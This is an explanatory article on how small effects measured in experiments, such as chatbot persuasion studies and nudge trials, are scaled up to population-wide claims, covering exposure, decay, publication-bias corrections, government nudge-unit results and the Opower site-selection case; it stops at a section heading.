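# Scaling Small Behavioral Effects Up to Claims About AI's Impact on Whole Populations

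## What does it mean to scale up a small effect?

A population-scale claim about AI is an estimate of how many people in a whole population AI has changed or will change, based on an effect measured in a sample. Examples include forecasts of how many votes chatbots will swing and estimates of how many people a chatbot could talk out of a conspiracy theory or draw into emotional dependence. Researchers often measure only a modest shift in the answers of a few thousand participants, and the large number comes from multiplying that shift by millions of users.

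Behavioral scientists reasoned this way about nudges before chatbots existed. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, such as by putting fruit at eye level in a canteen, and aims to alter behavior without banning options or changing their price much. A nudge that moves a few people in a hundred looks valuable when a government considers using it on everybody.

### Experiments and their units

The evidence for such claims comes mostly from randomized experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment (a message, a nudge, a conversation with a chatbot) or a control group and compare the two groups. The control group stands in for the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the treated people without the treatment. Nobody can observe that directly. EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a guide from a network of governance researchers, gives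 the example of a woman who takes an aspirin. We can see how her headache turns out with the pill, but not how it would have turned out without it. An experiment therefore yields an average effect for a group and cannot show which individuals changed because of the treatment.

In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, usually pay them, show them a message or give them a conversation, and question them about it. In a field experiment, people encounter the treatment in their ordinary lives. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran both on the same pool of 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot instructed to argue, whenever there was a natural opening, against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone. Another group used an ordinary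 chatbot for the same period, then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject during the final survey. The results look very different depending on the unit used to report them.

| Unit | One open conversation in a survey | Eight weeks of covert persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (SD) | 0.36 | 0.034 |
| Points on a five-point agreement scale | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Percentage points (pp) of support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 21 | 1 |

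A percentage point (pp) is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 10% to 12% is 2 pp, though a press release could also call it a 20% increase. An SD effect, which many papers write as Cohen's d, is the difference between the treated and control groups divided by the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of its spread. On the basic-income scale the standard deviation was about 1.4 points, which is why 0.49 points became 0.36 SD. Dividing this way lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but it doesn't show how many people changed sides. That depends on how many were near the line between opposing and supporting, so no fixed rate converts SDs into percentage points. An effect can also be statistically significant in SDs but not in percentage points. The 0.034 SD effect of covert persuasion narrowly passed the researchers' test of significance, while the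 matching 1 pp effect had a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7 pp, which includes zero.

Percentage points of average agreement can be mistaken for percentages of people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 and reported effects as changes in the average rating. Elite debaters produced a shift of 8.3 pp. That does not mean 8.3 voters in every hundred changed sides, because the same average could come from everyone moving about eight points, with almost nobody crossing the midpoint, or from a few people reversing their view completely. The researchers therefore counted conversions separately. Of those who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human persuader.

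### From an effect to a number of people

To get from an effect to a headcount, a forecaster needs a product:

**people affected = population × share exposed × effect among the exposed × share of the effect that lasts × share not offset by rival influence or by what would have happened anyway**

Public-health evaluators have long done similar arithmetic. In the RE-AIM framework, they score a program on reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance, then multiply the five scores to estimate its effect on a population. A simpler version multiplies only reach and effectiveness. The Zambian evaluation *Operational demonstration and process evaluation of non-pneumatic anti-shock garment (NASG) introduction* put reach at 88% (the share of participating health facilities that used the garment) and effectiveness at 97% (the share of uses that were clinically appropriate). The product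 is about 85%, but estimates of AI's influence seldom start from figures that high.

The people in the experiment have to resemble the population that the claim is about. EGAP notes that with a large random sample and full take-up of the treatment, the average effect in the sample matches the population's in expectation. Paid volunteers on a survey platform are not a random sample. If the effect varies between people, settings or studies by more than chance, which is called heterogeneity, the average among volunteers may be wrong for everyone else.

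Exposure, meaning whether and how often a person actually receives the message or conversation, can be very low. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the broader point that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An error in estimating exposure can therefore distort a claim about a whole population far more than an error in estimating persuasiveness.

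Research on public opinion has long separated exposure from effect. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, built on earlier work that treated opinion change as two steps: a person first receives a political message, and then accepts or rejects it. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, Zaller (1992) assumed that people vary greatly in how much attention they pay to politics, and therefore in how many messages they receive, and that they react critically only to the extent that they know the subject. Attentive people hear many messages but have the knowledge to resist them, while inattentive people might accept more of what they hear but hear little.

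A survey experiment removes this tension by showing the message to attentive and inattentive people alike, so its result includes the reactions of people who would never have seen the message on their own. Multiplying that result by the share of people realistically exposed gives only an approximation, because the people who start political conversations with a chatbot may be the hardest to persuade.

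### The effect of an offer and the effect of a treatment

In field experiments, many people assigned to a treatment never receive it, so researchers report two effects. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to the treatment, including those who never received it. The effect among the exposed is the estimated effect on people who received the treatment because the researchers assigned them to it.

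EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* gives an example with invented numbers. Researchers assign 100 people to a treatment and 80 take it. The average outcome is 50 in the assigned group and 10 in the control group, so the intention-to-treat effect is 40. If the assignment did nothing to the 20 who did not take the treatment, the whole difference must come from the 80 who did, and the effect among them is 40 / 0.8 = 50. This estimate applies only to people who take the treatment when assigned to it. The guide mentions a study of childbearing and mothers' employment in which such people made up 6% of the population.

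In the covert chatbot experiment, assignment raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Velez and colleagues divided the intention-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD by that increase to get an effect of 0.068 SD among the exposed. This is still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, because a passing argument in a chat about something else is a weaker dose than a conversation devoted to the subject. The share exposed and the effect among the exposed can be multiplied only if both refer to the same dose. An intention-to-treat effect already includes the people who never received the message, so a forecaster who starts from one should not discount for them again.

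Dividing by exposure also makes the result sensitive to guesses about how many people were exposed. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of politicians' rhetoric, used the persuasion rate, which divides the difference in an outcome (here, the share of people who donate) by the difference in exposure, then adjusts for people who would have donated anyway. The same data gave a rate of 0.94% if the rhetoric could reach everyone in an average county and 9.45% if it reached a tenth of them.

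### What happens after the conversation

Decay is the fading of an effect after the treatment ends. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot immediately raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points (some 40%) remained a month later. On an average of three related questions, about 57% of the effect remained. Repeated exposure could counteract decay, but evidence for this is limited. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short article or clip could last up to a week, and concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants to detect accumulation over several doses.

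Even a lasting effect may leave the total unchanged if an opposing influence offsets it. Zaller's 1991 model has two opposing streams of messages, as in an election campaign, and either or both may move a person. Ben Tappin, who studies persuasion, argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect on society also depends on what its use replaces. In one experiment Tappin describes, people spent 15 minutes either talking with an early chatbot, talking with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount after the chatbot and the stranger, and did not fall in the other two groups. So almost all of the chatbot's benefit counts if it replaces YouTube, but almost none does if it replaces talking with a stranger. If the chatbot replaces something better, the last term of the product is negative.

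A survey experiment usually measures only the effect among the exposed. The researchers guarantee exposure, ask their questions within minutes, let no opponent reply, and give the control group a neutral task. Anyone who multiplies the result by a whole population is assuming that everyone is exposed, that the effect persists in full, and that nothing offsets it. Some forecasters correct for this with a deflator, a single fraction that they multiply by the experimental effect to estimate the effect in real use. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners for such a fraction for video advertisements that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. Because nobody can skip these advertisements, the fraction mostly covers attention and artificial conditions, and a forecaster would still have to estimate how many people the advertisement reaches.

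The outcome measured in the experiment can also differ from the outcome in the claim. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012) defends the core of the two-step model but accepts newer evidence that partisans who adopt their leaders' positions give those positions little weight when they vote. A shift in stated opinion therefore can't be treated as a shift in votes, even if every other term in the product is right.

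### An invented example

Suppose that in a survey experiment, a conversation with a chatbot raises support for a policy by 5 percentage points, and that the chatbot has 100 million users. A quick calculation gives 5 million new supporters.

If only 10% of users ever have such a conversation, the figure falls from 5 million to 500,000. If 40% of the effect lasts until the day of the vote, it falls to 200,000. If rival messages, or persuasion that would have happened anyway, cancel half of what remains, it falls to 100,000. None of these discounts looks extreme, but together they reduce the first estimate by a factor of fifty.

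With 40% exposure, 60% persistence and a 20% offset, the same 5 pp effect gives 960,000 supporters. An honest forecast from this experiment would span at least a factor of ten, mostly because of quantities the experimenters never measured. Each figure is also a net change. A gain of 100,000 supporters could mean that 100,000 people changed their minds, or that 150,000 moved toward the policy and 50,000 moved away from it.

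One error in scaling up is to multiply an inflated effect. Studies with significant or welcome results are more likely to be published, and this publication bias can raise the average effect in a meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies. Multiplication then inflates the final estimate by the same proportion. If the true effect in the invented example were 1 percentage point, the correct answer would be 20,000 people, and the original estimate would be too high even with every other term correct.

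It is also a mistake to dismiss a real effect because it is small. The 100,000 people in the example are one user in a thousand, a change almost no survey could detect, but that number would exceed the winning margin in many elections. Velez and colleagues mainly found that covert persuasion achieved little, but they say that effects of the size they measured could matter in a close race.

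## How large are nudge effects after correcting for publication bias?

One team pooled hundreds of nudge experiments and reported an average effect of 0.43 SD in the corrected version of its paper. Within months, other researchers reanalyzed the same data to correct for publication bias and put the average close to zero. If half of a population already performs a yes-or-no behavior, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.43 SD is a rise of 21.5 points, or 215,000 people in every million. An effect of 0.04 SD is a rise of 2 points, or 20,000 people.

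### The studies behind the average

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, searched four databases for experiments on nudges or "choice architecture", the way a designer arranges people's options. They kept randomized experiments that measured individuals' behavior in a real or hypothetical choice. They excluded experiments that combined several nudges, or a nudge with a large financial incentive, so that each estimate would reflect a single technique.

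The nudges fall into three types. Information nudges change what people know about their options, as when a utility sends households a letter comparing their energy use with their neighbors'. Structure nudges change how the options are arranged, as when a country registers everyone as an organ donor unless they object. Assistance nudges, such as reminders, help people act on intentions they already have.

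The first version of the analysis gave an average effect of 0.45 SD. According to the blog post *How effective is nudging? #3*, the researchers later updated 50 effect sizes and removed a few that came from a retracted study. The revised analysis includes 447 effect sizes from 212 publications, with more than two million participants, and gives an average of 0.43 SD.

Mertens and colleagues also repeated an estimate of what one nudge could achieve nationally. Employees in a savings program committed in advance to save part of their future raises, and their savings rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6%. If the program were extended across the United States, it would add an estimated total of about $25 billion a year to retirement contributions for each 1% rise in savings rates.

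The researchers looked for publication bias and found that small studies reported larger effects than big ones, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Their corrected average was 0.31 SD assuming moderate bias and 0.08 SD assuming severe bias. They judged that the data only partly supported the severe assumption, reported the uncorrected average as their main result, and concluded that nudges work across many kinds of behavior, populations and places. The statistician Beth Tipton objected, in comments that appear in the blog post *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis*, that nobody would accept an observational study whose abstract gave only the unadjusted estimate.

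### How selection inflates an average

An invented example shows how publication bias works. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 0.10 SD and many teams test it, each with 50 people in the treatment group and 50 in the control group. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.20 SD. A result usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so a team needs an estimate of at least 0.39 SD to reach significance.

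The true effect is only a quarter of that. A team can reach the threshold only if chance pushes its estimate up by 0.29 SD or more, which happens to about 7% of teams. If journals publish only significant positive results, the published studies average about 0.48 SD, nearly five times the truth. No team has to cheat for this to happen. Larger studies reduce the distortion and eventually remove it:

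| People per group | Standard error (SD) | Smallest significant estimate (SD) | Share of studies published | Average published effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 7% | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.063 | 0.12 | 35% | 0.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | almost 100% | 0.10 |

Averaging a hundred small published studies in a meta-analysis cancels much of the chance error in each one, but it doesn't correct for selective publication, so the combined estimate is precise but biased.

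Much of the early criticism of Mertens and colleagues' meta-analysis concerned suspect papers. As first published, it included eleven papers by Brian Wansink, a food researcher whose university found that he had committed research misconduct, and one paper that a journal had retracted over fabricated data. Mertens and colleagues had already excluded Wansink's retracted papers, and leaving out the rest did not change the pattern of results. The blog post *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis* argues that selection within the other 200 or so papers distorted the results far more, because honest but noisy studies that pass a significance filter also overestimate effects.

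Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, looked for signs of publication bias in the corrected data. In four of the six domains of behavior, the reported effects stop abruptly at or slightly below zero, as they would if researchers or journals had suppressed unfavorable results. A few very large effects also pull the average up to 0.43 SD. About 63% of all effects, and 73% of those in health, fall below that average. A typical published nudge is therefore weaker than the average suggests, even before any correction for publication bias.

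### What a selection model does

A selection model is a statistical attempt to reconstruct the filter between the studies people ran and the studies that reached print. The analyst proceeds in steps:

1. Describe the results that researchers would report if every study reached print. True effects vary around some average, and each estimate misses its own true effect by roughly its standard error.
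2. Divide the possible results into bands, for example significant positive results, non-significant positive results and negative results.
3. Give each band a chance of publication relative to significant positive results. A band with a chance of 0.1 reaches print a tenth as often.
4. For each published study, calculate how likely its result is once the filter has operated. This is the chance of obtaining the result, times the chance of publishing it, divided by the chance that a study of that size reaches print at all.
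5. Search for the average effect, the spread of effects and the publication chances that together make the whole set of published results most likely.

Suppose 1,000 teams run the 50-person version of the experiment above, and journals publish every significant positive result but only a tenth of the others. About 72 significant studies and 93 others are published, with an average estimate of 0.25 SD. Published estimates just above 0.39 SD, the threshold for significance, are ten times as common as those just below it. A smooth spread of true effects would not produce a jump at exactly that point. The selection model treats the jump as the result of selective publication and in effect counts each of the 93 studies ten times, which brings the average back to 0.10 SD. The method is less reliable when almost no studies without a significant positive result are published, because the analyst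 must then infer the missing results from an assumed distribution of true effects.

Mertens and colleagues used a simpler variant in which they fixed the publication chances in advance. The average effect would be 0.31 SD under one of their assumptions and 0.08 SD under the other, but their analysis doesn't show which assumption holds. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, instead estimated the publication chances from the data and got an average of −0.01 SD (standard error 0.02). They also tried two simpler corrections. Averaging only the studies large enough to detect the effect reliably gave 0.07 SD. Trim and fill, which adds imaginary studies until the results balance on both sides of the average, gave 0.08 SD.

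### What robust Bayesian meta-analysis averages over

Other corrections use the relationship between study size and effect size. In the table above, the average published effect falls from 0.48 to 0.10 SD as the standard error falls from 0.20 to 0.02. An analyst can fit a line through such points and extend it to a standard error of zero, which represents an infinitely large study. The precision-effect test (PET) uses the standard error, and a companion method, PEESE, uses its square.

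The choice between PET and PEESE matters when true effects are small. A PET line through the smallest and largest studies in the table gives 0.06 SD, which is too low, while PEESE gives almost exactly 0.10. If the true effect were zero, PET would correctly give zero and PEESE would give 0.04. An analyst who doesn't already know whether an effect exists can't be sure which method to use.

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) uses robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which averages many models instead of choosing one. The models differ in whether nudges have any average effect, whether true effects vary between studies, and whether publication bias is present. Models that include bias represent it with a selection model, PET or PEESE. The analyst gives each model a starting probability, then shifts weight toward the models that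 best predict the published results. The final estimate is a weighted average that includes the models in which the average effect is exactly zero.

Applied to Mertens and colleagues' data, this method gave an average effect of 0.04 SD, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true average with 95% probability, given the models) from 0.00 to 0.14. Maier and colleagues also reported a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. It was 0.95 for a zero average over a non-zero one, so the two predicted the data almost equally well. Starting from even odds, the models without an effect therefore kept about half the weight. The 0.04 SD estimate averages over both sets of models, so the models with an effect must have given an average of about 0.08 SD.

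Many publications contributed several results, and the full correction could not handle that structure. Maier and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the most precise result from each study. This gave 0.11 SD and weak evidence for an effect. The results for some of the subgroups, in SDs, were:

| Subgroup | Uncorrected average | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise result per study |
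|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Food choices | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Financial choices | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The evidence favored an average effect of zero for information and assistance nudges. It was inconclusive for structure nudges, which include defaults, with a credible interval of 0.00 to 0.43 in the analysis of all results.

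### Whether an average nudge exists

In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022) object to both the corrected and uncorrected averages. They examined the largest and smallest effects in two groups of studies, one on food-choice nudges and one on reminders, and asked whether averaging them made sense.

The largest food effect, 3.08 SD, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when it served 50% larger pasta portions. Barbara Rolls, who led the research, told the bloggers that the study involved no nudge at all. The size of the effect is also an artifact of measuring it in standard deviations. Everyone who finished the pasta got the same score, so scores varied very little, and dividing by a small standard deviation gives a large result. For calories eaten over the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80 SD.

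The largest reminder effect, 1.18 SD, came from a trial that sent teenagers text messages about bedtime. The messages had no significant effect on sleep among all 46 participants, but they did among the 20 non-Hispanic White participants. Only the subgroup result entered the meta-analysis, after Mertens and colleagues asked for the other participants' results and received no reply. This added a selection bias that the original study did not have. Simmons and colleagues also doubt the corrected average of zero for financial nudges, since it would mean that making one type of car insurance the default has no more effect than reminding borrowers of a promise to repay.

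Maier and colleagues replied in a *Rejoinder* on their blog, Bayesian Spectacles. They agree that the nudges differ greatly but point out that Mertens and colleagues chose the pool. They argue that policymakers can still use the average to judge what to expect from a nudge picked at random and to temper a surprising result from a small study. They also calculate that, after correction, only 21.5% of the effects in the pool exceed 0.3 SD. They would now add "overall" to their title, because they never found that every nudge fails.

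Which side is right depends on the claim. A health ministry that wants to know whether more nudging would be worthwhile needs something like the average effect. If it plans to make generic drugs the default on prescription forms, it needs studies of that default. The uncorrected 0.43 SD is a poor guide in both cases.

Nudge effects also vary so much that the average is a weak prediction for any single case. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, compare nudging to a sleeping pill with the same average effect and variability. The pill would add 8 minutes of sleep a night on average, but it might add as much as 108 minutes or take away as much as 92, and nobody could tell in advance which. Some of that spread may not be real, since Szaszi, Higney and colleagues note in a 2022 letter that publication bias possibly causes much of the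 variation between studies.

### Which nudges hold up

Among nudges, defaults have the best evidence. In their letter, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues estimated average effects near zero after correction but named defaults as an exception. The 2025 review by Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues describes a default experiment that found a significant effect in 10 of 11 groups of participants, with sizes from about 0.2 to 0.9 SD. But in a meta-analysis that the review cites, 17% of default studies found no effect and 3.5% found an effect in the wrong direction. In one study, patients who were mailed a prescheduled colonoscopy appointment were less likely to attend than patients who had to make their own.

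David Yeager, a psychologist who also signed the 2022 letter, suggests in *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis* that much of the difference depends on how many decisions a nudge has to influence. A default on a pension form needs to work only once, and studies of such nudges often find effects of around 1 SD. A message on an energy bill has to influence people every evening when they turn out the lights. Yeager puts the best results for that kind of nudge at about 0.02 SD, or a 2–3% cut in energy use. On this account, the 0.43 SD figure describes neither kind, and trials of nudges on repeated behavior will look like failures to anyone who expects an effect that large.

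*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favors, not on whether they know about the nudge. *Small on average* (Busch, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 110 studies of food behavior in which the average effect was much smaller than many had hoped. Changes to defaults and to the food on offer consistently outperformed labels and information campaigns.

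Preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and analysis before collecting data, offer a check that does not rely on a statistical correction. According to the 2025 review, preregistered nudge experiments average 0.23 SD, about half of Mertens and colleagues' headline figure but well above zero. This average may still be somewhat high, because researchers can leave disappointing preregistered studies unpublished.

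### The reanalyses of 2026

In September 2026 the blog Replication Index returned to the Mertens data in *What is the Effect of Nudging?*. The post criticizes the assumption, made in the first step of a selection model, that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. With an average near zero, such a curve implies that almost as many nudges backfire as succeed. Using Maier and colleagues' average of 0.04 SD and spread of 0.32, about 45% of true effects fall below zero. Yet 91% of the estimates in the pool are positive, so the models imply that a large number of negative results went unpublished.

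The same data fit another possible explanation, in which few nudges backfire, most do almost nothing and a minority work well. This would give a lopsided distribution with a long positive tail. The published results alone can't show which explanation is correct. Replication Index therefore averaged only the positive half of each fitted curve, which gave 0.26 SD for Maier and colleagues' model and 0.44 SD for the selection model that Szaszi and colleagues used.

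These two figures mostly measure how much nudge effects vary, because the positive half of any wide curve centered on zero has a positive average. They are less reassuring than they look, since a government that must choose a nudge before knowing whether it works cannot choose only from the positive half.

Replication Index's other analysis used z-curve, a method that does not rely on the bell curve and estimates from the strength of the published evidence how often studies like these should reach significance. Among the positive results, 66% were significant, compared with an expected 46%. The interval for the expected figure ran from 17% to 73%, which is consistent with either no suppression or a great deal. After correction, the average effect behind the positive results was 0.37 SD, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. About 72% of the significant positive findings would be expected to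 reach significance again if the studies were repeated exactly. This is good evidence that some published nudges have real effects, but weaker evidence about the average nudge, because the analysis left out the studies with negative results.

Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) applied RoBMA to a different pool in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. They used 144 estimates that Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues (2019) had collected for *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action*. The estimates came from 91 field studies of measures without financial incentives, such as energy feedback, comparisons with neighbors and public commitments. The average improvement was 0.093 SD before correction and 0.000 after, and the data favored a zero average over a non-zero one by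 a factor of 63.5. The remaining variation between studies was only 0.04 SD, which leaves less room for a few highly successful measures than the Mertens data do.

The uncorrected average effect falls steeply as studies get larger, much as in the invented example. Studies with fewer than 100 people per group averaged 0.335 SD, those with 100 to 500 averaged 0.137, and those with more than 500 averaged 0.028. Detecting an effect as small as 0.028 SD would take about 40,100 participants, and fewer than half of the estimates in the largest size category came from samples that large.

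Self-selection could also explain that decline. Many of the small trials recruited volunteers who were already interested in saving energy or recycling, and they may respond more strongly than households that never asked to take part. The average effect was 0.278 SD for self-selected participants and 0.040 SD for everyone else. When Hardaker and colleagues removed PET and PEESE, which treat the decline as bias, and kept only selection models, the estimate was 0.064 SD and the evidence was inconclusive. The strong evidence for zero therefore depends on how one interprets the smaller effects in large studies. That interpretation matters less for claims about whole populations, because they resemble the large samples of non-volunteers.

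Broader syntheses also point to small average effects. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses covering nudges, incentives and training in health, finance and sustainability. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 SD after correction (credible interval 0.044 to 0.08). Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, summarizes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses of nudges alone, in which the corrected average was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the 14 were rated low or critically low in quality, and the synthesis found no feature that reliably distinguished successful nudges.

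If all we know about an intervention is that it is a nudge, 0.1 SD is already a generous starting estimate of its effect. Defaults justify a higher estimate, with a wide margin of error. Every correction behind these figures involves guessing at unpublished studies. In their 2025 review, Szaszi and colleagues say the most robust remedy is a complete set of published and unpublished trials, which researchers can assemble only in very rare cases.

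## What happens when governments run nudges on millions of people?

A nudge unit is a team that applies behavioral science to public services, and governments have set up more than 200 of them. Two American units recorded every trial they ran from 2015 on, published or not and whatever the result, and shared all the records with two economists. One, the Office of Evaluation Sciences, works with US federal agencies. The other, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organization, works mostly with cities.

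In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) found that the nudge units had run 165 trials by July 2019, involving almost 37 million people, and that 87% of the results had never appeared in a paper. They kept the 126 randomized trials that had a clear control group and a yes-or-no outcome and did not offer money or change a default. Most tested a reworded letter, postcard or email, such as a simpler, more personal message reminding members of the armed forces to re-enroll in a savings plan. For comparison, they applied the same rules to published nudge trials from two earlier meta-analyses, and 26 qualified.

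| | Journal trials | Nudge-unit trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| Participants | 505,337 | 23.5 million |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Control group that took the action | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average effect | 8.7 pp | 1.4 pp |
| Median effect | 4.1 pp | 0.5 pp |

The average effect in the government trials was 1.4 percentage points, about a sixth of the published average of 8.7. In a mailing to a million people, that means 14,000 extra people paying a fine or booking an appointment, rather than 87,000. The smaller effect has a standard error of 0.3 points, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Nudges like these also usually cost almost nothing extra, because the agency often only has to change the wording of a message.

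The effects behind the average were also very uneven. Three quarters of the government nudges had an effect of 1.4 pp or less, and a website redesign meant to attract applications to a city board had a negative effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that about 78% of the trials come from a group with an average effect of 0.35 pp, and the rest from a group with an average effect of 5.1 pp. A unit that runs ten trials should therefore expect perhaps two clear successes.

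Multiplying the average effect of 1.4 pp by the 23.5 million participants would probably overstate the number of people affected, because the average gives every nudge the same weight whether it reached a thousand people or a million. The federal trials covered 21.5 million of the participants and averaged 1.0 pp, while the much smaller city trials averaged 1.7 pp.

### Why the published effects are larger

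Most of the gap comes from the selective publication described in the previous section, which biases results most when studies are small. The typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 pp or more, compared with 0.8 pp for the typical government trial. The strongest result was within one standard error above the significance threshold in nine of the published papers, but within one standard error below it in only two. The government trials show no such jump at the threshold.

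DellaVigna and Linos fitted a selection model that does not assume true effects follow a single symmetrical bell curve, the assumption that Replication Index criticized in other corrections of nudge research. They estimate that a trial with no significant result was a tenth as likely to be published as a trial with at least one. Correcting for this lowers the journal average from 8.7 to 3.9 pp, which closes about two thirds of the gap. In versions of the model that also include the features of the nudges, selective publication accounts for 77% of the gap and those features for about 20%. Overall, they put the share due to selective publication at "about 70 percent".

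They then used the model to simulate what the average published effect would be under different conditions:

| Nudges like those in | Study size typical of | Selective publication? | Average effect that readers would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | Journals | Yes | 7.33 pp |
| Journals | Nudge units | Yes | 6.26 pp |
| Journals | Journals | No | 3.81 pp |
| Nudge units | Journals | Yes | 3.35 pp |
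| Nudge units | Nudge units | Yes | 2.43 pp |
| Nudge units | Journals | No | 1.39 pp |
| Nudge units | Nudge units | No | 1.40 pp |

Small studies do not bias the average effect if every result is published, as the last two rows show. But if the government's nudges had been tested in academic-sized studies and gone through academic publishing, their average effect would have looked more than twice as large as it was.

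The nudges also differed. Researchers delivered 28% of the journal nudges in person, while the units delivered under 1% that way. The in-person journal nudges averaged 14.8 pp. Journal trials also more often redesigned the choice itself or dealt with environmental behavior, where effects were large. Federal trials with a university researcher on the team did no better than federal trials overall, with both averaging 1.0 pp.

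The 70/20 split is imprecise. Controlling only for the nudges' features shrinks the gap from 7.3 to 2.4 percentage points, while controlling only for study size eliminates it. The two overlap because in-person nudges usually ran on small samples, so a large published effect for such a nudge could reflect a stronger treatment, a chance result in a small study, or both. In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos wrote that publication bias could account for the whole difference. The share that the published article attributes to publication bias has a standard error of about 20 to 25 percentage points.

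The comparison can't show that any particular nudge loses five sixths of its effect when a government adopts it, because the units did not repeat the published experiments. Some published nudges may be unusually good ideas that would work just as well in a government mailing. The units also worked under tighter constraints. Their staff rated how close the final version came to the one they had wanted at an average of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics gave 4. DellaVigna and Linos therefore think 1.4 pp is probably a lower bound on what behavioral science can do. The data also include almost no defaults, the type of nudge with the best evidence, and an agency that tests several messages can then use only the best.

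### When the first sites are unusually favorable

Researchers have to follow one treatment as it spreads to see how scale changes its effect. In a report for the US National Academies, Linos calls the loss of effect during this process the "voltage drop". Bird, Castleman and colleagues (2019), in *Nudging at Scale*, list three common causes: the program departs from its original design, the places that first tested it were not typical, or its success depended on circumstances that differ elsewhere.

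The best-measured case of testing in untypical places is a program by the company Opower, which mails households a report comparing their electricity use with their neighbors'. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) uses results from 111 randomized trials of the program, covering 8.6 million households, about one in twelve in the United States. The mailings differed little between sites except in how often they arrived, and only about 0.6% of households opted out in the first year. Differences in results between sites therefore come mainly from the households and the utility companies.

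In the first ten sites, the reports cut electricity use by about 1.7%. Those sites included 508,000 households across the country, which is far better evidence than most programs have. Allcott used them to predict the effect in the next 101 sites, adjusting for differences in income, heating, house size and other characteristics. He predicted cuts of 1.7% or 1.9%, depending on the method, but the actual average was 1.26%. For a nationwide program, the error would have overstated first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

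The early sites were favorable partly because of which utilities signed up. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to join, and their customers responded more strongly. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the program worked, and their customers responded less, perhaps because they trusted their utility less. Little of this selection was deliberate. According to Opower's president, neither the company nor the utilities knew much beforehand about how effects would vary.

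Utility characteristics explain just under a third of the decline in effect between early and late sites. Even with 111 trials, Allcott could not guarantee an unbiased forecast for the whole country. The adjustments did not help either, because the predicted and actual effects at individual sites were uncorrelated. Still, extrapolating from trials elsewhere worked better than estimating the effect at the same site without a randomized control group, so Allcott does not recommend giving up on experiments.

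The drop had begun even earlier. In the academic experiment that inspired the program, researchers hung comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb. The effects were three to six times as large as in Opower's first ten sites. Almost all of the drop came between that experiment and the first large rollout, and the effect later fell by only about a quarter. The reports reduced electricity use at all 111 sites, by between 0.5% and 2.6%.

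### When the population changes

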